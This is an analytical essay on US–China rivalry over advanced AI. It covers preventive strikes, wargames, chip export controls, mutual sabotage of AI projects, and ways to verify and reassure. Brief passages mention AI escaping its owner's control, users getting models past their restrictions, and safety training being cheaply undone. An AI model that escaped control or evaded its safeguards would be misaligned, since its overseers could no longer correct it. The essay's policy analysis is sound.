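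Stokes does not speak for the US government, and plans for an attack often don't lead to one. The 1963 plan to bomb China's nuclear sites, for example, was never carried out. But if officials in Beijing learned of the public discussion, they would have another reason to hide their best work and spread out their data centres, which would make it harder for Americans to tell whether China was close to AGI.

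An attack would also be hard to time. CNAS divides the contest into four phases: both countries pursue AGI, one is about to build it, one has it, and both have it. A country that was behind would be most tempted to attack in the second phase, and a country with a monopoly in the third. But CNAS warns that the phases may blur together if AGI arrives gradually or nobody can observe its arrival. Governments might then miss the moment, or repeatedly think it had come.

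### What RAND's players did

No government has yet faced this decision, but exercises offer some evidence about how officials might react. RAND has been running a series called Day After AGI, in which the players advise the American president during a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of one scenario, Two Moonshots. A facilitator played the national security adviser, and the players discussed courses of action prepared by their staffs.

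In the first turn, the players learned from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion trying to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company said it had crossed a performance threshold that it claimed represented AGI, and asked for direct government support.

Many of the players wanted to help American companies, often through public investment and looser energy regulation, and some suggested giving the companies access to sensitive or even classified data. The players also had no reliable way to check technical claims, such as whether China's timetable was realistic or whether the American company had really built AGI, and they wanted the government to be able to find out quickly.

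Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Players' views of that advantage also affected how seriously they considered options that might destabilise relations with China.

Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity recommended speeding up American work or countering China's, while those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage in return for an understanding with China. Predd and colleagues do not list a military attack among the main responses.

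That is only weak evidence that a real government would hold back. If each run had a 30 per cent chance of ending in an attack, six runs would still produce no attack about 12 per cent of the time. The players also knew that no one would die, and they all played Americans, so the exercise couldn't show how Chinese leaders would respond to an American breakthrough. The second turn gave the apparent lead to an American company, which made restraint easier. A scenario in which China announced AGI first would have been a harder test.

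Role-play is better at showing the questions people ask and the beliefs behind their choices. Two Moonshots is more useful for this than the Paris war game, whose rules reflected its designers' own views, because RAND's players had to work out for themselves how much a lead was worth. Their answers supported the view that leaders who expect a decisive advantage will take greater risks.

### Jack Clark's dilemma

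If belief in AI's power makes leaders more willing to attack, people who warn governments about that power may be adding to the danger. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, drew this conclusion from RAND's work in October 2025. He asked whether it was better to inform policymakers fully about how AI might change the world, or to mostly avoid the subject and hope that powerful AI would bring stability when it arrived. Clark thought RAND's findings cast some doubt on most people's immediate answer, that keeping leaders uninformed is crazy. He thought the future of conflict over AI probably depends on whether national leaders come to believe in AGI.

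Silence would also be dangerous. Companies advertise their best results, so governments will eventually hear about a breakthrough. Leaders who first take AI seriously during a crisis will have little time to think, and they might believe a rumour that better-informed advisers would have dismissed. In 1964, careful study of what a Chinese bomb would change made American officials less willing to attack.

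Warnings also differ in what they lead people to fear. A leader who hears that the first country to build superintelligence will rule the world has a reason to race and perhaps to attack. One who also hears that the winner might lose control of its AI has less reason to want to win. In RAND's exercise, the players who took loss of control most seriously were the ones who sought an agreement with China. But the same fear could make a government more willing to attack if it was sure its rival would go ahead anyway, since destroying the rival's data centres might seem the only way to prevent a disaster for everyone.

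## Export controls, sabotage and the threat to disable a rival's AI

A government that fears a rival's AI can try to hold it back without going to war. The mildest method is to refuse to sell chips to the rival. Covert sabotage is more severe, then open cyberattacks, then strikes on data centres. The more severe methods work faster, but they are harder to hide and more likely to bring retaliation.

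| Method | How soon it works | What the rival knows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Over months or years | Who imposed them | The rival may find other suppliers or make its own chips |
| Covert sabotage | Days to months | Perhaps nothing | It stops working once the rival finds it |
| Open cyberattack | Immediately | That someone attacked, and often who | The rival repairs the damage and improves its defences |
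| Strikes on facilities | Immediately | Usually who attacked and how | The rival may respond with war |

The United States has used the first method, export controls, against China since 2022. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued in March 2025 that the threat of the other three could deter any great power from trying to dominate the rest through AI.

### How chip controls work

On 7 October 2022 the United States began requiring companies to get a licence, which officials would usually refuse, to sell China the most powerful AI chips or the machines for making them. The controls also cover foreign factories that use American technology, so TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips, can't freely make equally powerful ones for Chinese customers.

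The United States banned the export to China of both chips and the machines used to make them. If it had banned only one, China could have kept importing chips or bought the machines to make its own. Together, the bans are meant to leave Chinese developers short of compute for years, so that they run fewer experiments, train smaller models and serve fewer customers.

Export controls take time to work, because chips bought before a ban keep working for years. The first rules also covered only chips that were fast both at calculating and at exchanging data with other chips, so Nvidia sold China versions with slower connections. Washington ended those sales in late 2023, but DeepSeek already had enough of the slower chips, and trained the model behind R1 on about 2,000 of them. *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips* describes other changes that autumn, which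 restricted more kinds of chipmaking machine and extended the licence requirement for them to 21 more countries.

American policy has since loosened and tightened again. From 15 January 2026 officials would review proposed sales to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case, rather than presume that they should be refused, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities*. Sellers had to certify that there were enough of the chips in the United States and have a third party test them there. In May the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) told exporters that they still needed licences to supply advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, even if the chips were going to another country.

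### The rule of 19 November 2026

A Chinese company that can't import a chip can still rent one abroad and use it over the internet. For example, *The Business Times*, citing the *New York Times*, reported that a company called Speedmatrix was running Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Malaysia.

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts remote access to American technology. It is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing controls, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

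*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), a client guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains the rule. Suppliers of advanced chips anywhere in the world need a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to Chinese companies or their foreign subsidiaries. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. That equals about 760 Nvidia H100 chips, far fewer than a developer needs to train a frontier model.

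Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so a provider can't stay under the limit by dividing a customer's chips among linked sites. Data centres already over the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need licences for advanced chips too, because American officials think companies there have passed chips on to China. American companies operating in those countries are exempt.

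The rule applies to suppliers who know how the chips will be used, so a Chinese company might still get access through an intermediary that hides who the customer is. Even so, The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reports that the rule and American companies' efforts against distillation threaten methods Chinese developers have long relied on.

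Moonshot expects that its releases could come a year apart instead of six months, which would leave it further behind the American frontier. Its best model was 64 days behind when it came out in November, and that lag grows daily until the next release. Moonshot would therefore be about five months behind on average with a release every six months, and about eight months behind with one a year, even if each new model started as close to the frontier as the last.

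That estimate covers only Moonshot and assumes that it loses all its overseas compute. Z.ai expects a shorter delay. It had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up a trained model), in November 2026. A person familiar with its plans told The Business Times that the new rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. These forecasts came from anonymous sources when the rule had been in force for only a week.

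### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026 China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies. Chan (2026) reports in *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* that the draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents designed for national defence. It could also restrict exports of models with at least 2 trillion parameters or certain world-leading abilities, and of some chip designs.

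The draft has large exceptions. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The controls would exempt technology that developers had already published, and open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The commerce ministry said it wanted to prevent misuse, including by AI that writes malicious software on its own. Public consultation closed on 15 November, but exporters have had to register some transfers since the day of the announcement.

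These controls would slow the United States much less than the American controls slow China. Chinese companies can't yet make enough of the chips they need, whereas American companies already have better models than Chinese companies do.

The draft matters more for its effect on what outsiders can learn about Chinese progress. Reuters had reported in July that Chinese officials were discussing limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. If Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models, American analysts would lose much of their evidence about how far behind China is.

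The United States has also tried to restrict access to finished models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department asked Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but later lifted the restrictions. The November rule formally removed the export category that the Biden administration had created for the files of trained models, so American controls now focus mainly on chips.

### Whether the controls preserve a lead

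There is good evidence that export controls hold Chinese developers back. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. According to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, the controls have helped keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead, though Chinese companies are finding ways around the controls.

The main argument against the controls is that they push China to make its own chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called them a failure in May 2025 and said they had given Chinese competitors the energy and government support to develop faster. Huang was not neutral, because Nvidia had lost sales, but a year later Meituan trained a competitive model entirely on Chinese chips, which supports his point.

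Scarcity also encourages developers to use compute more efficiently. On 23 November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, and said that a new design let it perform as well as models with two to three trillion. If Z.ai is right, better algorithms partly make up for the chips that the controls block, and algorithms are much harder for American analysts to see than chips.

China would probably have sought self-reliance anyway. It set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the American controls. In 2025 Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip that the United States was willing to let them buy. But the controls changed the incentives of private Chinese companies, which had preferred Nvidia's chips and now had to help domestic suppliers improve.

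The disagreement is partly about timing. Controls slow China now, but later they leave the United States facing a strong Chinese chip industry that it can't influence. Someone who expects the most important advances in AI within three years will probably think the controls are worthwhile. Someone who expects the contest to last for 20 years may prefer China to stay dependent on American chips, because Washington could then threaten to cut off the supply.

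A longer lead also isn't necessarily safer. A Chinese government that expects to catch up has reason to wait, and successful controls would remove that reason. Mazarr writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that, according to most reports, Chinese officials don't see a moment of great strategic disadvantage approaching. He wrote that before the November rule, and their government may become less relaxed if Chinese developers do fall much further behind.

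### Taiwan's chip plants

TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and its most important plants are in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. Some people in Taiwan call these plants a "silicon shield". They hope China won't attack an island whose factories it needs, and that the United States will defend the island for the same reason.

The controls weaken the first half of that shield because Chinese companies can't buy TSMC's best AI chips. If a war stopped production, China would lose less than before, while American companies would lose most of their supply.

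Suppose, to use invented figures, that American companies have 10 units of compute and gain 10 more each year from Taiwan, while Chinese companies have 2 and gain 1 a year from plants at home. After two years the Americans would have 30 units and the Chinese 4, a ratio of 7.5 to one. If the Taiwanese plants stopped working and other plants could supply the Americans with only 1 unit a year, the Americans would have 12 units after two years, and the ratio would be three to one. A government desperate to slow American AI could therefore do so by disabling Taiwan's plants, without striking the United States, though American forces might well join a war over Taiwan.

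If China captured Taiwan's chip plants, it could not expect to keep them running. They need Dutch machines, Japanese chemicals, American software and thousands of experienced engineers, and would soon stop working without them. China also still buys large numbers of less advanced chips from Taiwan, and a war would badly damage its trade. In January 2024 Bloomberg Economics estimated that a war over the island would cost about $10 trillion, or a tenth of the world's annual output.

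China's claim to Taiwan is much older than the chip industry, so chips would be at most one reason for a war. They could still affect its timing, particularly if Chinese leaders believed that American AI would soon make the island impossible to take.

The United States has a strong reason to defend Taiwan while American companies depend on it for chips. TSMC's new plants in Arizona will reduce that dependence. Attacking Taiwan would then do less to slow American AI, but the United States may also be less willing to fight for it.

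### Covert sabotage and open cyberattacks

The aim of covert sabotage is to make a rival's project fail without revealing that anyone has interfered. Stuxnet damaged Iran's centrifuges this way. The equivalent for AI would be to make a training run produce a disappointing model, so that its developers blame their own research.

Large training runs go wrong so often that sabotage might be hard to notice. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model in 2024, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, and traced most of them to faulty hardware. A company expecting sabotage could also mistake an ordinary fault for an attack.

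Hidden sabotage can't deter a rival that doesn't know about it. To use it as a threat, a government has to reveal that it can get into its rival's systems, and the rival will then look for the weakness and repair it. One partial solution is Delaney's suggestion that China could claim to have planted hidden flaws in American models, whether or not it had. The United States might then be afraid to use those models in its armed forces, which it would have to do to gain a decisive advantage.

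An open cyberattack can do more damage than a covert one because the attacker doesn't have to disguise it. States already carry out many cyberattacks on one another, so another would be less shocking than a missile strike. But the victim can repair its systems and hit back. AI may also make such attacks less effective over time, because a developer whose AI is good at finding software flaws can use it to fix flaws in its own software.

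### Iran's strikes on data centres in the Gulf

Iran's drone strikes on three Amazon sites on 1 March 2026 provide the clearest evidence of how data centres stand up to a physical attack. Drones hit two of the sites, in the United Arab Emirates, and another damaged the third, in Bahrain, by landing nearby. Amazon warned that recovery would be slow because of the physical damage and advised customers to move their work to other parts of the world.

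Amazon divides its computing in each region among several groups of data centres, so that customers can carry on if one group fails. The drones disabled two of the three groups in the Emirates. This arrangement protects customers well against a fire or power cut at one site, but much less well against an enemy that attacks several sites on the same day.

Iran is much weaker than the United States, but its targets in the Emirates were just across the Gulf, whereas most American AI data centres are thousands of miles from China. An attacker might also expect a milder response to a strike on an American company's building abroad than to one on American soil. That is a reason for concern about plans to build very large AI data centres in the Gulf.

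Iran's strikes don't show how long such an attack would delay an AI breakthrough, because Iran was not trying to stop one and the sites it hit mostly served ordinary businesses.

### The case for mutual sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call their theory Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. It says that states will deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that tries. The reasoning has five steps:

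1. A state that alone controlled superintelligence would threaten the survival of every other state. If it lost control of the AI, the AI itself would threaten them all.
2. Rivals would find out in time, because frontier AI requires very large data centres and many employees, whom spies can reach.
3. Rivals could disable the project, because complex computer systems are much easier to disrupt than to protect.
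4. They would rather do this than accept domination or disaster.
5. The leading state knows all this, so it doesn't try for dominance in the first place.

Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* summarizes the first and boldest step in the argument as the claim that superintelligence leads to world domination.

The paper describes a ladder of escalation. A state would begin by spying on a rival's project and then try covert sabotage. If that failed, it could move to open cyberattacks and then to strikes on data centres, though the paper says strikes would probably be unnecessary. The last step is wider hostilities. Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to discuss the ladder with each other beforehand, so that none of them mistakes a limited act of sabotage for the start of a war.

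The proposal also calls for companies to build data centres away from cities. An attack on a remote site would kill fewer people, so the victim would have less reason to respond with war. But a leader would also find such an attack easier to order. The proposal accepts that risk because the threat deters rivals only if they believe someone would carry it out.

The threat of sabotage, known as MAIM, is the most criticized of the three parts of the paper's strategy. The other two are keeping dangerous AI and advanced chips away from terrorists and other hostile groups, and staying economically and militarily competitive.

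### Can rivals see the danger, and would they know when to act?

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) was an early critique, published for RAND. Mazarr later restated its main points, which were that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, and that each side would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia". The result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

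In a published reply to the critics, Hendrycks and a colleague, Adam Khoja, argue that the watching state doesn't need to see everything, since its spies should notice a change that takes months or years. Delaney writes that people who favour mutual sabotage might want the United States to stop short of the highest level of computer security, so that China could see what American projects were doing.

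Keeping security weak so that rivals can see each other's AI progress would have a serious drawback, because it would also help thieves, criminals and terrorists. Spies might still miss a sudden improvement in algorithms, which could be the most alarming kind of change.

Even a rival with perfect information would have no obvious point at which to attack, because a company can add chips and automate its research gradually, unlike a nuclear strike, which is a single event. The usual candidate for a red line is recursive self-improvement, which Delaney calls fuzzy. Even Anthropic and METR disagreed about when Anthropic had crossed a similar line.

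Two replies come from ordinary military practice. First, a vague threat can still deter. Russia doesn't know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot down one of its aircraft, but it is probably more cautious than if it knew that nobody would ever fire. Second, a state can show where its limits are by starting with small attacks, which leave time to negotiate.

Both replies are reasonable, but they work better for aircraft than for AI research, because everybody can see a pilot turn back. A company that slowed its research after a warning would find that hard to prove, so the small attacks might continue.

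Events in 2026 provide a partial test of whether recursive self-improvement is a red line that would provoke sabotage. Amodei has announced that this process is starting, but no government is known to have sabotaged an American model in response. Rivals may not believe the companies, may expect to catch up, or may have attacked in secret.

### Would the attacks work?

The RAND critics argue that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. They also point out that if a country reached superintelligence before its rival attacked, it could use the superintelligence to block the attack, so a country that moved fast enough could ignore the threat.

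An attack could succeed without destroying everything, because most frontier compute is in a small number of very large sites and a delay may be enough. Delaney counts an attack as effective if it sets American AI back at least six months. With Chinese models three to seven months behind, a delay of that length could remove most or all of the American lead if China's own projects kept going.

The leader's own calculation shows how effective a threat has to be. Suppose a monopoly on superintelligence is worth 10 to the leader, developing it alongside its rival is worth 5, and a failed attempt at a monopoly is worth nothing. An attack does 1 of other damage whether or not it stops the project. If the rival attacks with probability a, and an attack stops the project with probability s, trying for a monopoly is worth:

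10 − a(10s + 1)

The leader is deterred only if this is less than 5.

| Chance that an attack would stop the project | The leader is deterred if it expects an attack with a probability above |
|---|---|
| 80% | 56% |
| 60% | 71% |
| 50% | 83% |
| 40% or less | Never |

A rival whose attacks usually fail therefore can't deter this leader, even if the leader is certain the rival will attack. The threat is stronger if the rival can try again. With two independent attempts, each with a 50 per cent chance of success, the threshold falls from 83 to 56 per cent. Fear of a wider war would lower the threshold further.

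False alarms have the opposite effect. Suppose an attack has an 80 per cent chance of working, but the rival can see so little of what the leader is doing that there is a 30 per cent chance it will attack even if the leader holds back. Restraint is then worth only 3.5 to the leader, and the probability needed to deter it rises from 56 to 72 per cent. A country has less reason to hold back if its rival might attack anyway, so poor visibility weakens the threat as well as making mistakes more likely.

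### Moving the computers out of reach

A country that expected sabotage could put its data centres underground or spread its training over many sites. But according to Delaney, either measure would take a lot of time, effort and money, which might itself let China catch up.

Epoch AI could trace only 15 per cent of the world's frontier AI chips to particular buildings, so an attack on the best-known sites could leave much of the compute untouched.

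RAND researchers have proposed making this kind of protection a deliberate policy. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the American AI industry resilient enough that attacking it would not be worthwhile. Mazarr suggests hiding, dispersing and defending parts of the industry for the same reason.

Mazarr thinks Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) reverses the lesson of the Cold War. Mutual assured destruction kept the peace because neither side could disarm the other by striking first, whereas MAIM requires both sides to remain able and ready to strike first.

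A government that protects its AI by moving it underground looks as if it is preparing to race, and its rival can see less of what it is doing. The rival might then attack before the work is finished.

### Could the two sides keep the conflict small?

A country would probably retaliate if its data centres were attacked. AI computing is closely tied to the rest of the economy and to the armed forces, so an attack meant only to slow AI research might look like the start of a larger attack. Delaney lists possible attacks, from cyberattacks up to nuclear weapons, and thinks each step is much less likely than the one before.

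Supporters of MAIM reply that the United States would probably prefer a settlement. The American public cares much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating China, and an agreement that left both countries secure would give Washington most of what it wanted. China could make a settlement easier to reach by limiting its own AI at the same time. If it attacked American projects while racing ahead with its own, the United States would be much more likely to escalate.

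That reply depends on leaders being able to risk looking as if they have given in. Delaney recognises that they may not be able to, and suggests that a president could present a slowdown as a response to America's own safety concerns. This might work after covert sabotage, which the public need not know about, but would be much harder after a missile strike.

Russia is a harder case for supporters of the theory. It can't compete with the United States in AI, so it has little to offer in return for an American slowdown and may have more reason than China to attack.

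### How likely, and how desirable?

Delaney roughly estimates a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If so, he thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that China would attack effectively enough to cause a six-month delay, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplied together, these give about a 25 per cent chance that threats or attacks would hold back American AI.

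The result is sensitive to small changes in the estimates. It would be 39 per cent if each were ten percentage points higher and 15 per cent if each were ten points lower. The second claim also leaves out the best outcome for the theory, in which the threat alone is enough and China never has to attack. Delaney mentions that the United States might not race at all if it expected to have to back down, but he doesn't give separate odds for that case.

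Mazarr questions the first claim. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, and at different times in different fields, so that no single moment would let one country dominate the rest. He also thinks that bombing a rival's data centres could do nothing about many of the dangers along the way, such as terrorists using AI to make a pathogen.

AI progress in 2026 was uneven in the way Mazarr describes. AI solved famous problems in mathematics but still needed people for the most important parts of its own training. He expects a long and gradual transition, but that looks less likely now that METR has found progress at Anthropic speeding up.

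Supporters of mutual sabotage hope that it would force both countries to slow down and give researchers more time to make AI safe, but it would also carry some risk of war. Suppose that an unrestrained race had a 30 per cent chance of ending in an AI catastrophe, that a forced slowdown would cut this to 10 per cent, and that a nuclear war would be as bad as an AI catastrophe. The slowdown would be worthwhile if the threats used to bring it about had less than about a 22 per cent chance of causing a nuclear war. If the race had only a 12 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, and the slowdown still cut this to 10 per cent, the limit would be about 2 per cent.

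People who disagree about the danger of AI will therefore disagree about how to build and defend data centres. Those who favour mutual sabotage would put them in remote places and leave them somewhat exposed, while those who would rather the United States raced ahead would harden them and have Washington promise severe retaliation for any attack.

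## Ways to weaken the incentives to hide and to strike

Governments have other ways to avoid a war over AI besides threatening sabotage. They could protect their data centres so that an attack would achieve little, or find a believable way to promise not to abuse a lead. They could let rivals see more of their progress, so that rivals would have to guess less. They could also agree to slow AI development, so that any lead would grow more slowly.

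### Denying, punishing and reassuring

Karl Mueller, in the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, describes three approaches to a rival that is considering a preventive attack. A government can deny the attacker success, punish it for attacking, or reassure it that an attack is unnecessary.

If a country believes that it faces a 50 per cent chance of domination, that an attack would have a 50 per cent chance of preventing it, and that domination and nuclear war are equally bad, it should accept up to a 33 per cent risk of nuclear war from attacking. Denial that cut the attack's chance of success to 20 per cent would lower that limit to 17 per cent. Reassurance that cut the perceived chance of domination to 12.5 per cent would lower it to 7 per cent, and both together would lower it to 3 per cent. Punishment does not change the limit but makes the attacker's risk more likely to exceed it.

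The AGI Rideout strategy, which Frelinger and Mueller proposed for RAND in 2026, is based on denial. In nuclear planning, a force that can "ride out" an attack survives it and can still respond, so its commanders don't have to fire on a warning that may be false. The equivalent for AI is an industry that keeps working after losing some of its data centres. Companies would need spare chips and power at separate sites, and copies of their models in several places.

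An industry with a large lead in compute can more easily survive an attack. If American companies had five times as much compute as Chinese ones, they would still have more after losing three-quarters of it. But a company in a close race has little reason to pay for spare capacity, so the government would probably have to pay for it or require it. And spare capacity deters an attack only if the attacker knows the industry would survive, but revealing where that capacity is would make it easier to destroy.

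Punishment depends on finding out who attacked, which may be hard after covert sabotage. It is also least effective against a government that expects to lose everything if it does nothing. Protecting the leader's AI from attack can increase that fear, because a project is more alarming when nobody can stop it. Denial and punishment therefore work better if the leader can also reassure its rivals.

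### What makes a promise of restraint believable

Patell and Guest examine how the United States could promise not to threaten other countries' survival, even if AI made that easy. They call using AI to make such threats "trampling". A promise alone doesn't solve the commitment problem, because the United States might break it once strong enough. They propose attaching a cost to the promise and compare four kinds of cost.

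Suppose crushing a rival would be worth 10 to an aggressive American government and 0 to a restrained one, and a preventive war would be worth -5 to either. The government makes its promise, and the rival, which can't tell which kind of government it faces, decides whether to attack. If it doesn't, the United States gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to use it. The table shows what an aggressive government would get at that point if each kind of cost came to 12.

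| Kind of cost | Possible example | If it crushes the rival | If it holds back |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A private assurance | 10 | 0 |
| Tying hands: due only if it breaks the promise | A public vow that would be embarrassing to break | −2 | 0 |
| Sunk: paid now, whatever it does later | Research on AI that refuses to help with conquest | −2 | −12 |
| Instalment: paid later, whatever it does | Continuing that research every year | −2 | −12 |
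| Reducible: paid now, recovered by keeping the promise | A deposit held by another country | −2 | 0 |

Tying hands and reducible costs work in this example because even an aggressive government does better by holding back. The rival doesn't need to know which sort of government it faces, though it is still uncertain. Sunk and instalment costs fail because crushing the rival still leaves an aggressive government 10 better off than holding back.

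Sunk costs don't prove good intentions either. A restrained government would pay up to 5 to avoid losing 5 in a war. An aggressive one would pay up to 15, because peace would also give it the chance to crush its rival. A very expensive gesture might therefore look suspicious.

Breaking a real promise is unlikely to carry a penalty as high as 12. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States seemed to gain. Other countries usually punish broken promises by refusing to cooperate later, which would matter little to a state that no longer needed their cooperation. Patell and Guest think some penalty would remain, since Americans might prefer to outgrow their rivals than to rule them as tyrants, but probably not enough to make a promise believable by itself.

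### How growing power and new leaders weaken a promise

Patell and Guest call one difficulty the "power shift" problem. A penalty that restrains the United States today must still restrain it after AI has made it much richer and stronger. A deposit worth 12 is enough when crushing a rival is worth 10. If AI raised that gain to 100, or made the economy so large that the deposit was trivial, the promise would stop being believable when the rival most needed it.

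The "type shift" problem is that a government's aims can change. In standard models of signalling, a state is either restrained or aggressive and stays that way, whoever leads it. If each of three successive governments independently had a 90 per cent chance of being restrained, the chance that all three would be restrained is only about 73 per cent.

Regular diplomacy helps more with a rival's worries about changing American aims than with its worries about growing American power. Assurances are easy to give, so a rival will discount what it hears, but repeated meetings give it a chance to notice whether American aims are changing. The United States can also learn from these meetings whether its promises are reassuring the rival, which it might otherwise discover only when the rival attacked.

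### Removing the option to crush a rival

If the United States could no longer break a promise, that promise would not depend on anyone's intentions. Patell and Guest call measures that make a promise unbreakable foreclosure guarantees. For example, American developers could build AI that lacked the abilities needed for conquest, or that refused to use them even when its operators asked.

Nobody knows how to do this reliably. Users often get models to do things their developers tried to prevent, and anyone who has the model's files can cheaply undo much of its safety training. A model that refused to design weapons might still make scientific discoveries that led to them, or help build a successor without the same limits. A guarantee that passed from each model to the next would also be dangerous, because it could lock in a mistake or a malicious instruction.

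Weapons might be easier to restrict than AI. An "active shield", a weapon that can fire only in response to an attack, would have to identify attacks correctly, and both its owner and its enemies would have reasons to feed it false information. A missile that shut down on entering a particular country's airspace would only need to track its location. Such limits would reassure a rival only if they covered most of the American arsenal.

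The deposit in the table could consist of AI chips. The United States would place many of its chips in a country it did not control, and American companies would use them over the internet. If the United States attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. Unlike money, the chips could stay on deposit indefinitely, because their owners would still benefit from them. The host would have to be independent enough to act against Washington and quick enough to do so before American forces arrived. The chips would also be closer to foreign missiles and spies.

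Patell and Guest also consider automatic penalties, such as a switch that would cut the power to military data centres if the United States struck first. Their precedent is the "snapback" in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which brought back UN sanctions after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used it in 2025, but Russia and China refused to accept that the sanctions had returned, which shows that even an automatic penalty can depend on powerful states to carry it out.

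Patell and Guest accept that these ideas are speculative and that the US government is very unlikely to agree to them today. A country willing to give up control of its chips or weapons to calm a rival would probably find it easier to limit the AI in the first place.

### Why a doubtful rival is easier to reassure

Reassurance doesn't have to be perfect if the rival already has doubts. Suppose a rival would gain by going to war only if it thought its chance of being crushed was above 26 per cent. It thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that AI can give a decisive advantage, a 70 per cent chance that the United States will get it if so, and a 70 per cent chance that the United States would then crush it. Multiplied together, these give a 34 per cent chance of being crushed, which is high enough for the rival to go to war.

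If American promises lowered only the rival's estimate of the chance that it would be crushed, from 70 to 50 per cent, the combined probability would fall to about 25 per cent and war would no longer be worthwhile for the rival. A rival that was certain of the first two claims would be much harder to satisfy, because the United States would have to lower that estimate from 70 per cent to below 26 per cent.

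The promise may not need to last forever either. A rival that expects to catch up in three years only needs to believe in American restraint until then.

Small measures could help while governments are still unsure what AI can do. Patell and Guest suggest appointing officials with a record of restraint and writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how government AI systems should behave. Congress could also demand a say before any first strike. The wording of that requirement would matter. A 2014 bill on war powers covered only combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, and an attack using AI might not meet either condition. Covert action would need separate rules, since existing exceptions could keep most of Congress uninformed indefinitely.

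Some of these measures could alarm rivals. For example, new rules for secret weapons designed by AI might lead them to think that such weapons were nearly ready. Routine, general rules adopted early would be safer than dramatic ones adopted in a crisis, but governments have less reason to adopt any rules when they aren't frightened.

### Evaluators inside the companies

A developer's restraint is easier to believe if someone independent can see what it is doing. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its own safety rules, report incidents, and help assess both how it trained models and the finished models. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. According to Amodei, the company had begun working with such evaluators by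 November.

Permanent access makes it harder to hide a model between inspections. But evaluators can tell the public only what they are free to publish. METR learned a lot about the acceleration at Anthropic, but Anthropic removed most of the strongest evidence from its report. A bank supervisor also has a regulator's legal powers, whereas Anthropic made its commitment voluntarily. Evaluators would have more influence if the law guaranteed their access and let them report to officials without the company's consent.

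Evaluators could reassure American officials and competing companies more easily than they could reassure the Chinese government, which would have little reason to trust an American organisation working inside an American company. China would need its own inspectors, neutral inspectors, or equipment that both sides could check.

### What states can verify about each other's AI

Patell and Guest explain that before relying on an American guarantee, a rival would have to verify that the AI systems it knew about were as harmless as Washington claimed, and that there were no powerful systems it didn't know about. They cite Harack and colleagues (2025), who consider negative claims like the second especially difficult to verify. An inspector can show that a certain model ran on certain chips, but showing that no secret model exists requires accounting for nearly all the chips.

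Monitoring compute is the most promising way to verify agreements on AI, because chips are physical and few companies make them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 report by Baker and colleagues, finds that states could eventually combine six largely independent methods, including security features built into chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and programmes that protect whistleblowers. Many of these technologies don't exist yet or haven't been tested against a state determined to cheat.

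Several imperfect detection methods can together deter cheating. If each had a 30 per cent chance of discovering a secret programme, three independent methods would discover it 66 per cent of the time and six would do so 88 per cent of the time. In the example based on Debs and Monteiro's model, where a secret programme costs a quarter of what it would bring, the state starts one unless the chance of discovery is at least 75 per cent, so six methods would deter it but three would not. Six might still be too few if one trick could defeat several of them at once.

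Time is the main obstacle. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that flexible controls built into AI hardware could take several years to develop, while leads in AI last for months. Governments could start sooner with declarations of chip purchases and inspections of the largest sites. These measures would detect a big secret data centre but not a better algorithm running in a declared one.

### When more information speeds up the race

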